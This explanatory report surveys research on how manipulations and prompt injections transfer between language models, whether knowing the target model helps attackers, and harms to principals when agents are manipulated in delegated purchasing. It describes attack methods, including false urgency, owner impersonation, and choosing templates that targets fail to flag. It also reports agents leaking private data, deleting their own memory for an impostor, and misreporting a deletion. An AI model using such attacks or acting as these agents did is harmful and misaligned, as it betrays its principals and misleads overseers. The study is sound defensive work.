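Researchers test for shared weaknesses by taking a manipulation that worked on one model and trying it on others. They say the manipulation transfers if it still works. The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April of that year, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their operators' rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

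The organizers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Many worked there too, especially those that had succeeded against a robust model. Models from the same developer tended to fail in similar ways. One template, in which the attacker only had to fill in the forbidden task, worked for 45% to 58% of tasks on three Gemini models and for a third on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. Still, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes most attacks as closely tailored to a particular task and model.

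A later competition with 464 participants and 13 models focused on prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, the 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5.

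This asymmetry suggests that an attacker that does not know its target has a better chance with attacks that beat the most robust model. *PsychJail* (2026) offers similar evidence from programs trained to jailbreak models through persuasion over several messages, which did better on unfamiliar models if they had practised on a more robust one.

Both competitions hid the models' names from participants, so the thousands of successful attacks did not depend on knowing them. But participants saw how each anonymous model responded and could try again, which a supplier's agent may not be able to do. Participants could also adapt an idea from one model to the next, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may inflate the transfer rates.

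More recent experiments found high transfer without such a crowd. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested manipulated web pages that had worked in at least two of three runs on an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B. The same pages worked 80% to 97% of the time on agents from two other families, depending on the agent and its defence. *NameTrap* (2026) tested variable names that lead coding agents to write insecure programs. In 171 of 261 pairings, names devised by one model misled a different model at least once. In 68 of the pairings, the names worked better on the other model than on the one that devised them.

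*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding one true but misleading sentence to the evidence could turn a correct answer into a wrong one in all 18 models tested. With ten attempts per question, this succeeded 55% of the time on average for commercial models and 80% for open ones. It overturned nearly half of the medical answers that GPT-5.6 Terra had got right. Attackers had more success if they could test sentences on the target first, but sentences chosen without feedback also caused many errors.

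Other attacks hardly transfer to unrelated models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of characters that a program had optimized using the internals of Qwen3-4B. They worked 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, Seip and Hein's altered photos worked almost as well on three of four models that other developers had adapted from the original ones, but much less well on the fourth.

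This is probably because a false credential or a misleading argument depends on habits that most models acquire from similar text and training, while a computed string depends on the parameters of one model and its relatives. If so, knowing the other model's name helps the supplier's agent least when it uses ordinary persuasion, which is also what it can most easily write into a negotiation. The name could still help even when tricks transfer well, because a trick that works half the time on every model leaves room for another that works nine times in ten on one model.

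### How an attacker could learn a weakness

An agent may remember a weakness from its training data, but that knowledge can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. A seller's agent relying on the earlier result would have asked for the wrong row.

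An agent can search the web for newer information, including published evaluations. These mostly show which models are weak, and less often how to exploit the weakness. Dziemian and colleagues published success rates for each model and a ranking of strategies by family, but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and none on a closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States. The competition has continued, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, so results may be available for newer models. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards of each model's shopping biases, which would help buyers choose an agent but would also help sellers exploit its biases.

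Vulnerability databases, which list known software flaws by product and version, are another possible source. They work better for a fault in a harness, which its maker can describe and repair, than for a model's tendency to believe claims about deadlines.

Asking the purchasing agent about its own weak points would yield little. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour. When models had only an abstract description of a test, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with what they did. When they had a record of their earlier results, the correlation rose to 0.19, but another model that read the same record reached 0.28. An outsider can therefore use a model's published record at least as well as the model can, though even 0.28 is a weak basis for choosing a trick.

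An agent could also learn a model's weaknesses from its own dealings with it. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models set each other questions over 3,600 rounds, and each questioner saw how its opponent had done so far. Where a questioner had found a failure in a subject, the opponent failed 31% of that questioner's later questions on the subject, compared with 7% where the questioner had found none. When a different model set the questions, the figures were 18% and 4%, so one agent's findings could be useful to another. However, these failures were gaps in knowledge and reasoning, and a model that is poor at logic puzzles is not necessarily easy to manipulate.

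An agent can learn enough from sales figures to influence another model's choices. In another experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a seller's agent saw how often a shopping agent bought each of eight products and then rewrote the description of one. That product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model, although three-quarters of the individual rewrites had no significant effect.

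Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated this kind of learning over 20,000 rounds. A shopping platform and six sellers adjusted their behaviour by trial and error, keeping whatever raised their profit. The platform ranked the products, and the sellers chose their product descriptions and how much to bid for a better rank. The customers' shopping agent had fixed biases, such as favouring products near the top.

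When both the platform and the sellers learned, the quality that customers received minus the price they paid fell by 37%. It fell by 27% when only the platform learned, and rose by about 10% when only the sellers did. In the last case, the platform ranked products by quality, and the better sellers could afford more promotion. Sellers harmed customers only once the platform ranked products purely by sellers' bids. Neither side needed to communicate with the other, or to know anything about the shopping agent except what it bought.

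The shopping agent in this simulation was a formula based on measured biases, so the 37% is not an estimate of what real customers lose. Affonso also assumed that every customer's agent had the same biases. If agents ran on several models with different preferences, a seller that could tell the models apart could learn what worked on each and apply that knowledge to new customers. Otherwise, it would learn only what worked on average.

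Even without past dealings or published results, an attacker that knows the model's name can buy access to the same model. It can try a hundred false claims on its own copy without alerting the real counterpart, then use the one that worked best. Seip and Hein note this advantage for their altered photos, which a seller can test before uploading. The results may not carry over to the real agent, however, because the supplier would have to guess the workshop's instructions and harness. A false deadline that works on the bare model may fail if the owner has told the purchasing agent to check every deadline by phone.

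## Does knowing the model make manipulation more successful?

Knowing which model is the target seems to help an attacker only if the attacker also knows what works on that model. Choi and colleagues found that telling attacking models the name of their target made no difference, on average, to how often the jailbreaks worked. In a later study, an attacker with records of which prompt injections had worked on each model succeeded about ten percentage points more often than one that had to use the same injection on every model, though most of that gain came from one target. The attacking model's general ability can matter much more than knowing the target's name or having such records.

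### Explaining mathematics to a named model

Choi and colleagues used the same comparison in all three of their case studies, each with 100 items. A model wrote a text for another model, once knowing the reader's name and once with the reader described only as "another agent" or "Anonymous".

In the first, a "sender" restates and explains a competition mathematics problem, and a "solver" reads the explanation and gives only a final answer. Four senders from the GPT and Claude families wrote for six solvers. Telling the sender the solver's name raised the accuracy of the weaker solvers, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.3 70B, by up to 10%. It made almost no difference to the strongest solvers, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, which could probably follow either explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well with and without the name.

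Some of the gain may come from senders giving away the final answer, despite instructions not to, rather than from better teaching. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, o4-mini explains a problem about three dice to Mistral-7B and ends with the answer, 6/216. For an unnamed solver, it leaves the last step undone. Any weak solver would benefit from being given the answer, so the sender needed no information about Mistral-7B except that it was weak.

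The instructions also told senders to consider the solver's "capabilities and characteristics". The experiment therefore shows that models can adapt to a named solver when asked to, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

### Writing for a known judge

The second case study is closer to manipulation, because the answers are written to win over their reader. A model wrote two answers to each of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots, one with information about which model would judge it and one without. The judge then chose between the two. The table gives the win-lose ratio, which is the number of times the judge chose the informed answer divided by the number of times it did not.

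| Model writing the answers | GPT as judge | Claude as judge | DeepSeek as judge | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| Claude | 2.19 | 2.00 | 3.76 | 1.75 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 2.04 | 3.11 |
| Llama | 1.90 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 2.17 |

Nineteen of the 25 ratios exceed 1, but many of these could be due to chance. Over 100 questions, a judge that chose by coin toss would usually produce a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5. Ten ratios are above that range, and five of them are Claude's. Two are below it, both from DeepSeek, which did worse when it knew the judge was GPT or DeepSeek itself.

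Choi and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic adaptation to known judges, and suggest hiding models' names during evaluations. But Claude's informed answers did well with every judge, which could be because Claude writes in more detail whenever it is told that a named model will judge it. It could then beat its own uninformed answers without knowing anything about the particular judge. In all four printed examples, the judge is o4-mini, and it chose the more detailed answer.

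To separate the two explanations, the researchers could tell Claude that Llama will judge its answer and then give the answer to GPT. If that answer won as often as one written for GPT, Claude would be adapting to being judged in general, not to the specific judge. None of the three case studies includes this test.

The order of the answers may also have biased the results. In all four examples the informed answer comes first, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention shuffling. The judge was told to ignore the order, but if it still favoured the first answer, that would raise every ratio. The paper's formula counts ties as losses for the informed answer, which lowers the ratios.

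### Jailbreaking a named target

In the third case study, an attacking model rewrote 100 harmful requests from a public test set to make the target model more likely to comply. It rewrote each request twice, once knowing the target's name and once with the target called "Anonymous". Both times, it was instructed to use whatever it knew about how that target refuses requests. The target answered both versions, and GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as a refusal or a success for the attacker.

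The table shows the number of successes with the name divided by the number without it.

| Attacker | GPT as target | Claude as target | DeepSeek as target | Qwen as target | Llama as target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Llama | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Six ratios are above 1, six are below 1 and three equal 1. Their average is 0.995, so the name did not help overall. The largest change was in Llama's attacks on Claude, which had a quarter fewer successes with the name than without it.

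The paper's abstract nevertheless lists "increased jailbreak susceptibility" among the risks its case studies demonstrate, and its results section describes "an insignificant pattern of increased success". The figures support neither claim, but both phrases remain in the version published at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

### The link between pleasing judges and jailbreaking

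Choi and colleagues then compared the last two case studies and found a correlation of 0.394 between how well models adapted to known judges and how much knowing a target's name helped them jailbreak it. They take this to mean that models that are better at pleasing a known judge also tend to make better use of a target's name.

The correlation of 0.394 is weak and could easily be due to chance. Differences in adaptation account for about 16% of the variation in the jailbreak ratios (the square of the correlation). Pairing each figure in the jailbreaking table with the one for the same two models in the judging table gives 15 points, which reproduce the coefficient exactly. With 15 independent points, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.75, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

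Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because the points are not independent. They come from only three attackers and five targets, and the same requests recur throughout. Without the point for Claude and DeepSeek, which has a judge ratio of 3.76, the correlation falls to 0.31.

The evidence about which models are more dangerous is even weaker, because it covers only three attackers. Claude adapted most to judges and had the highest average jailbreak ratio, but DeepSeek adapted least and had the second highest, ahead of Llama.

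### Why the name might not have helped

Choi and colleagues attribute the result to the targets' strong safety training. If a model refuses nearly everything, knowing its name does little to help an attacker.

Another possibility, at least when DeepSeek is the attacker, is that the name had little left to improve because most requests already succeeded without it. Two of DeepSeek's ratios are 1.01. If each came from 100 requests to one model, at least 67 must have succeeded without the name, because with fewer successes even one more would have raised the ratio above 1.01. This inference fails if the figures are averages over several models in a family, which could hide much lower counts.

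The attackers may also have had very little information about their targets. According to the dates Choi and colleagues list, Llama's training data predate all the targets, so a Llama attacker could at most have associated the name "Claude" with an older Claude model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's data ran until October 2024, after the release of some of the targets but before the newest. Claude's average ratio was slightly higher than Llama's, which is consistent with this explanation, but the difference is too small to mean much.

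The experiment was also small. Each attacker had one attempt per request and one set of instructions, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might have changed the results. With 100 requests, a rise in success from 30% to 40% for a single pair of models could be due to chance. But a gain of that size across all 15 pairs would have raised the average ratio to about 1.33, so the results are evidence against a large benefit from the name alone, unless success was already near its maximum.

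They are weaker evidence about ordinary persuasion, which does not have to overcome a model's training to refuse. A purchasing agent comparing two offers resembles the judge in the second case study, so the supplier's agent might gain more from knowing the name of the buyer's model when it writes a sales pitch than when it attempts a jailbreak. The judging results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they lack the false-name condition.

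### An attacker with records of what works

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested a different kind of knowledge by comparing attackers that know which model they face with attackers that don't. The comparison is one part of *False Floors*, a paper mostly about safety routers, which are programs that decide which of several models should answer a request.

The study used published records of prompt injections hidden in "skill" files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. The attacks were meant to make the agent send out private data. The records covered six attack templates, or fixed wordings, and five target models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each template had many recorded runs, though not on every model.

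The informed attacker worked as follows:

1. It took a random half of the recorded runs.
2. For each model, it found the template that had succeeded most often in that half.
3. It used that template against the same model in the other half.

The generic attacker did the same but had to choose one template for all five models. A third attacker always used the most common template in the records. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison with 200 random splits. The last column of the table shows how often the target flagged the attack, meaning that its output indicated it had noticed the injected instructions.

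| Attacker | Success | Target flagged the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| Best single template for all models | 70.2% | 6.3% |
| Best template for each model | 80.6% | 2.3% |

The gap of 10.4 percentage points between the last two rows estimates how much it helps to know which model is being targeted, for these models and templates. Searching for a better general template did not help because the fixed one was already the most successful overall.

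The gain varied widely between models. Success rose from 54% to 96% against GPT-5.4-mini and from 50% to 63% against GPT-5.4. It fell from 60% to 57% against GPT-4o, since a template that does best in one half of the runs can do worse in the other. Success against the remaining two models did not change, because the fixed template was also the best one for them. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the average gain falls to 2.5 percentage points.

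The gain also depends on how one compares the runs. In the records, attacks succeeded in 70% of multi-turn runs and 23% of single-turn runs, so a template with a larger share of multi-turn runs would look more effective than it was. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared only runs with the same settings, the gain was 15.0 percentage points if every combination of settings counted equally, but 2.0 points if each counted in proportion to its number of runs. The uncertainty range for the lower figure includes zero, and a few small groups of runs with extreme success rates account for much of the higher figure.

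The data are narrow in other ways. All the attacks pursued the same kind of harm, and 91% of the runs without a defence came from one domain. The second half of the runs contained repeats of the same attacks in the same settings, so the test shows that a template's success carries over to another run, but not whether it carries over to a new task. One model judged almost all the outcomes.

The informed attacker was also a selection rule, not a language model. It had a record of what had worked on each target, so it never had to infer a weakness from a model's name. That may explain why it benefited when Choi's attackers did not. Someone could give a supplier's agent such a record, or the agent could build one by testing its own copy of the model, but the model's name alone would not be enough to produce one.

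### Avoiding detection

The clearest benefit of targeting in this study was that one model, GPT-5.4, noticed fewer attacks. With runs matched by their settings, GPT-5.4 flagged 22.6% of attacks that used the fixed template and 3.0% of those that used the template chosen for it, a drop of 19.6 points. Unlike the gain in success, this drop hardly depended on how Bhatti and Vaddina weighted the runs. They found the same drop when they searched GPT-5.4's own output for a fixed list of words instead of using the judge's verdicts.

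Only GPT-5.4 changed in this way. Three of the other models flagged nothing under either attacker, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already flagged the fixed template less than any other template. The attacker tried to avoid detection only when choosing between equally successful templates.

Attacks that the agent flagged nearly always failed. In the runs without a defence, 0.4% of flagged attacks succeeded, compared with 63% of unflagged ones. The same judge decided whether the agent had flagged an attack and whether the attack had succeeded, which may exaggerate the difference.

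The records also show that misidentifying the target can sharply reduce an attacker's success. The template that the attacker usually chose for GPT-5.4 never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 100 runs, and Sonnet flagged it in 99 of them. The fixed template worked on Sonnet 88% of the time. Switching from the fixed template to the GPT-5.4 template therefore raises the success rate by about 12.5 percentage points if the target is GPT-5.4 and lowers it by about 88 if the target is Sonnet. If those are the only two possible targets, switching improves the attacker's expected success rate only when the attacker is at least seven-eighths sure that it faces GPT-5.4. A trained classifier might reach that level of confidence, but the unaided guesses described earlier would not.

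Even a correct identification can mislead an attacker if the other side uses several models. Bhatti and Vaddina used the recorded runs to simulate a system that hands a task to a second, fallback model unless the first model flags an attack. Most of the models rarely or never flagged anything, so the fallback handled 94% to 98% of tasks. Compared with an attacker using the fixed template, one who chose a template for the first model did 5 to 11 points less harm, and one who knew both models did about 3 to 12 points more, depending on how the runs were matched.

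The half-informed attacker's loss came entirely from cases where Sonnet was the fallback, because only the fixed template worked on Sonnet. In the other cases, the same attacker did 2 to 9 points more harm than with the fixed template. The supplier's agent could have the same problem, because the model writing the workshop's messages may not be the one that approves the contract.

### Ability compared with identity

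A capable enough attacker may not need to know which model it is attacking. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), four reasoning models tried to jailbreak nine widely used models over several turns of conversation. The attackers, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, received instructions at the start and then planned and carried out the attacks on their own. The reported success rate "across all model combinations" was 97.14%.

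The 97% figure may be the share of harmful requests that worked in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, since the test set contained 70 requests and 68 out of 70 is 97.14%. In that case, the success rate of a typical conversation could be far lower. But the wording could also mean that 97% of all conversations succeeded.

Hagendorff and colleagues report no comparison between attackers that knew their target model and attackers that did not, so their result does not measure how much that knowledge helps. It does show that reasoning models can be effective jailbreakers with little human help, which makes it more plausible that one agent would attack another, whether or not it knew which model the other used.

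Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the effect of ability more systematically, with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. Each attacker then tried up to four published jailbreaking methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and saw the target's replies and a judge's feedback as it went along. For each pair, the researchers used the success rate of the best method as the result.

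They measured general ability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between their test scores and their average success. More capable targets were also harder to jailbreak. The relevant quantity was the capability gap, which Panfilov and colleagues defined as

*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

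Here *a* and *t* are the test scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions between 0 and 1. The logit turns a fraction into a number that can take any value, so that the gap has no upper or lower limit. For a typical target, the fitted relationship between the gap and the success rate *s* was

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × *δ* − 0.79.

If both models score 62%, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 45%, the rate rises to 60%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 12%. The 48-point difference between the last two cases is several times the average gain that *False Floors* found from knowing the model. The two studies used different attacks and counted success differently, so this comparison is only rough.

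Four early Llama models were exceptions, resisting attacks much better than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that unusually heavy safety training was the reason. An attacker that recognized one of these models could look for an easier target.

The attackers' scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics did. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. If so, the same skills could help a supplier's agent invent a convincing reason to hurry. But multiple-choice tests do not measure persuasiveness directly, and the correlation does not show causation.

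Knowing the target's identity may still matter, because Panfilov and colleagues compared different pairs of models, not the same pair with and without the target's name. A more capable attacker might make better use of the name, or might do so well without it that the name adds little. The existing experiments don't show which effect is larger. In the tutoring study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from knowing its reader's identity, but Claude models gained more than any others from knowing their judge's.

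### Knowing the model or trying again

Repeated attempts can make up for not knowing the model, which may explain part of the difference between these results. Choi's attackers had one attempt and could not learn from a refusal, while Panfilov's had up to 25 and saw every reply.

A rough calculation from the GPT-5.4 figures in *False Floors* suggests that, when an attacker can try twice, knowing the model makes success come sooner but no more often. The fixed template succeeded 50% of the time, and the one chosen for GPT-5.4 succeeded 63% of the time. Suppose an uninformed attacker starts with the fixed template, an informed one starts with the better template, and each tries the other template if the first fails. If the second attempt works as often as it would have alone, both attackers succeed 82% of the time.

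The result changes if the exchange ends as soon as the target notices an attack. Before runs were matched by settings, GPT-5.4 flagged the fixed template in 24% of runs and the better template in 4%, and almost none of the flagged attacks succeeded. The uninformed attacker therefore often loses its second attempt and succeeds about 66% of the time overall, compared with 79% for the informed attacker. Knowing the model again raises the success rate by about 13 points, almost entirely because the target is less likely to notice the first attempt.

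## What changes when companies and individuals delegate to agents

In most of the experiments described so far, a successful manipulation hurt nobody. A model wrote a forbidden answer, and the researchers counted it. In the plywood case, however, the workshop loses money because its owner delegated the purchase to an agent, and the workshop is bound by whatever terms the agent accepts.

### Delegation and advice

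A principal delegates when it gives an agent a task, access to private information and the authority to act, and stops watching each step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the principal also transfers responsibility and accountability. Software can't pay damages, though, so people and companies still have to answer for what an agent does.

A person who asks for advice still makes the decision. If the workshop's owner asks a chatbot whether €51 a sheet is reasonable, the chatbot may give a bad answer because it has read a supplier's false claims. But the owner can still doubt the answer, phone another supplier and refuse to sign. If an agent with authority to sign makes the same mistake, it commits the owner to a contract before anyone has had a chance to question the price.

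The line between recommending and deciding is blurred in practice. An owner who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it has delegated the decision to the agent.

### Committing money and data

A manipulated agent can harm its principal directly if it can spend money, change existing arrangements or pass on private information. Nobody can undo the disclosure of private information such as a medical record. Many transactions are reversible, since a customer can return goods and a bank can sometimes stop a payment. But the principal has to notice that something is wrong first, and the workshop's owner would not.

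*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) measured how often an outside agent could cause both kinds of harm. An assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 fictional people. It could read that person's emails, calendar and financial records, and use tools to send emails or cancel policies. A language model simulated the records and tools. To complete the plan, the assistant had to deal with a service provider's agent, which had 158 to 184 options to offer.

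The researchers told the provider's agent to do its normal job while also pursuing one of 864 attacks, and to give up after a few turns if the assistant resisted. In 611 of the attacks, the agent tried to obtain private information. In the other 253, it tried to get the assistant to act against the user's interests. About 61% of these were attempts to sell something unnecessary or unsuitable, and the rest were attempts to get the assistant to cancel existing plans or send harmful emails in the user's name.

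A privacy attack succeeded if the targeted detail appeared in the assistant's messages to the provider. A security attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the harmful action or put the unwanted item in its final plan. GPT-5 judged the results against a prepared list. The researchers tested all seven models on travel planning, and the table below shows the results. Each success rate has a margin of error of roughly three to ten percentage points. The last column gives the share of the required plan that the assistant completed during the privacy tests.

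| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

Every model gave away information more readily than it took a harmful action. The researchers tested only four models across all three domains. Privacy attacks on those four succeeded 64% of the time on average, and security attacks succeeded 33% of the time.

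Which model is safer to delegate to depends on what the company or individual has to lose. Across the three domains, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked private details in 73% of privacy attacks but took the harmful action in only 11% of security attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked private details in 38% of privacy attacks and took the harmful action in 24% of security attacks. An attacker that knew which model an agent ran on could use such results to decide whether to go after data or money, although Gomaa and colleagues did not test whether knowing the model helped.

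They conclude that more capable models leak more. This may be partly because weaker assistants completed less of the plan and so had fewer chances to reveal anything. Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, left about a third of its travel plans unfinished. More capable models were not always more likely to take harmful actions. Sonnet 4 completed nearly the whole plan and still resisted almost all the security attacks on travel planning.

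Leaks were most common when the provider legitimately needed a vaguer version of the information. An estate agent may need to know that a couple wants a guest room, but not that the parents visit every month from Vancouver. For insurance and property, Sonnet 4 revealed the exact detail in 91% to 94% of such cases, and still did so in 58% to 72% of cases where the information was irrelevant to the task. Telling the assistant to first consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced leaks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still leaked in 44% of the travel attacks, down from 67%.

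The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the assistants had no trusted source for checking the provider's claims. The results show that an agent can be talked into harming its principal during an ordinary-looking transaction, but not how often real service providers' agents would try to do this.

### Telling the principal from a stranger

A human buyer can tell a supplier's salesperson from their own boss, but an agent may confuse the two because the model receives everything as text. The harness can label each message with its sender, but the model may still act on a message from the wrong sender. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a structural feature of these agents that developers cannot simply fix.

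A study by Shapira and colleagues shows what can happen when strangers can talk to an agent. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents running in the OpenClaw harness, and some of the researchers tried to break the agents' defences. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and a shell for running programs on their own machines. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents eleven case studies, along with several attacks that failed.

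In several cases, someone got an agent to help them against its owner's interests just by making a request look like ordinary work. The two Claude agents ran most of the file and system commands requested by a researcher who had no authority over them. An agent called Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number, but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the full emails instead. The researchers had planted this information in the mailbox of the agent's fictional owner.

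False urgency also worked, much as it does for the supplier's agent in the plywood case. A researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, accused it of breaching his privacy and told it time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, and later the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

Another researcher exploited a real mistake. Ash had named six people in a public post without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy it offered. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed the researcher what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. Its owner then got it to stay with one message.

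In the most damaging attack, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

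The agents did resist many attacks. One refused more than 14 variants of disguised commands and fake system settings. Jarvis, after leaking the emails, refused to alter a bank account number in them. The two Claude agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. They checked the claim by asking that same chat account, which would not have helped if an impostor had been using it. The agents often recognized requests that resembled well-known attacks, but they were worse at recognizing harmful requests that looked like ordinary work.

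Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's communication channels. A more careful installation would have prevented some of the damage. But a purchasing agent cannot keep out all untrusted people, because it has to exchange messages with suppliers.

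People also fall for fake invoices and calls from someone pretending to be the boss. Neither of these studies gave human employees the same tests, so they do not show that agents are easier to deceive. Ash's failure in the private channel suggests one difference, though. A human assistant who had just turned away an impostor would probably be suspicious when the same request arrived by another route, but Ash had no record of the first attempt.

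### Exchanges that nobody reads

Delegation saves time because the principal does not have to read every message, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that a supplier's story made no sense. The usual safeguard is an approval step, in which the agent asks the principal before doing anything important. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, recommends an approval step for purchases from unusual merchants or for unusual amounts.

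At an approval step, the principal sees the proposed result and perhaps a summary, which the manipulated agent may have written. In one conversation from Gomaa and colleagues, a user wants to know whether their adventure sports insurance is adequate. The insurer's agent claims that a new package makes the existing sports cover redundant. The assistant cancels that cover and some medical cover without checking whether the new package includes climbing and diving. In its log, the assistant describes the two policies as overlapping and says it cancelled to avoid paying twice.

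A user who had to approve this cancellation would have seen it described as a sensible saving. They might still have stopped it, because they knew they went climbing and could ask about it. The workshop's owner has less information, and would see nothing suspicious in a request to approve €51 unless they knew that honest bargaining would have ended at €46.

An agent can also misreport what it has done. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email software. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail company's server. Ash's owner had to reinstall the software.

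A principal who reads the full transcript afterwards, as the researchers did, would see a supplier's claim about a rival customer but would still have to find out whether it was true. Reading every transcript would also take up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

### One weakness, many customers

A salesperson who discovers that one buyer panics about deadlines can exploit that buyer. If a model has the weakness, the same trick may work on every customer whose agent runs on that model. This can make an attack worthwhile even when no single victim would justify the effort. Suppose it costs the supplier €10,000 to find a trick that works on a particular model, and the trick brings in an extra €1,200 per order, as in the plywood case. The supplier would lose money by developing it for one workshop, but would profit from the ninth customer onwards.

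A shared weakness also makes companies lose money at the same time. If 100 companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing €1,000 to manipulation in a year, five of them lose money in an average year. If all 100 use the same model, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a trick that works on it, the average loss is the same, but all 100 companies lose money together in about one year in 20.

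Companies and individuals often don't know what behavior their agents have inherited from a model's developer. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent called Quinn, which ran on Kimi K2.5 and repeatedly stopped mid-reply when writing about the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher or research into censorship by language models. Its user saw only "An unknown error occurred". Nobody was manipulating Quinn, and its owner had not asked for this restriction. Anyone using the same model through the same service could have run into it.

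Differences between harnesses make customers of the same model less likely to share a weakness. A common model also helps defenders, because its developer can correct a weakness for all customers with one update, whereas a thousand companies would have to train their human buyers separately.

Agents can also pass a problem on to agents that run on other models or belong to other people. In one of the case studies, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained it, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence them too.

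### Companies and individuals

An individual's assistant may have access to records of their whole private life. In the tests by Gomaa and colleagues, the fictional users had medical histories, bank transactions and family emails in one collection of files. An individual's largest loss might be the permanent exposure of a private fact, or a single bad decision about a house. A company is more likely to delegate the same kind of transaction many times, so small losses on each order can add up. It also holds information about customers and employees, who had no say in whether an agent should handle it.

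Companies have more ways than individuals to discover a problem. A firm that buys plywood every month can compare prices before and after it started using an agent, while a person who buys one house has nothing to compare. A large firm can also test an agent against simulated suppliers before giving it any authority. Gomaa and colleagues have published their attacks and software, which would make such a test easier. Most consumers have to rely on the provider's testing.

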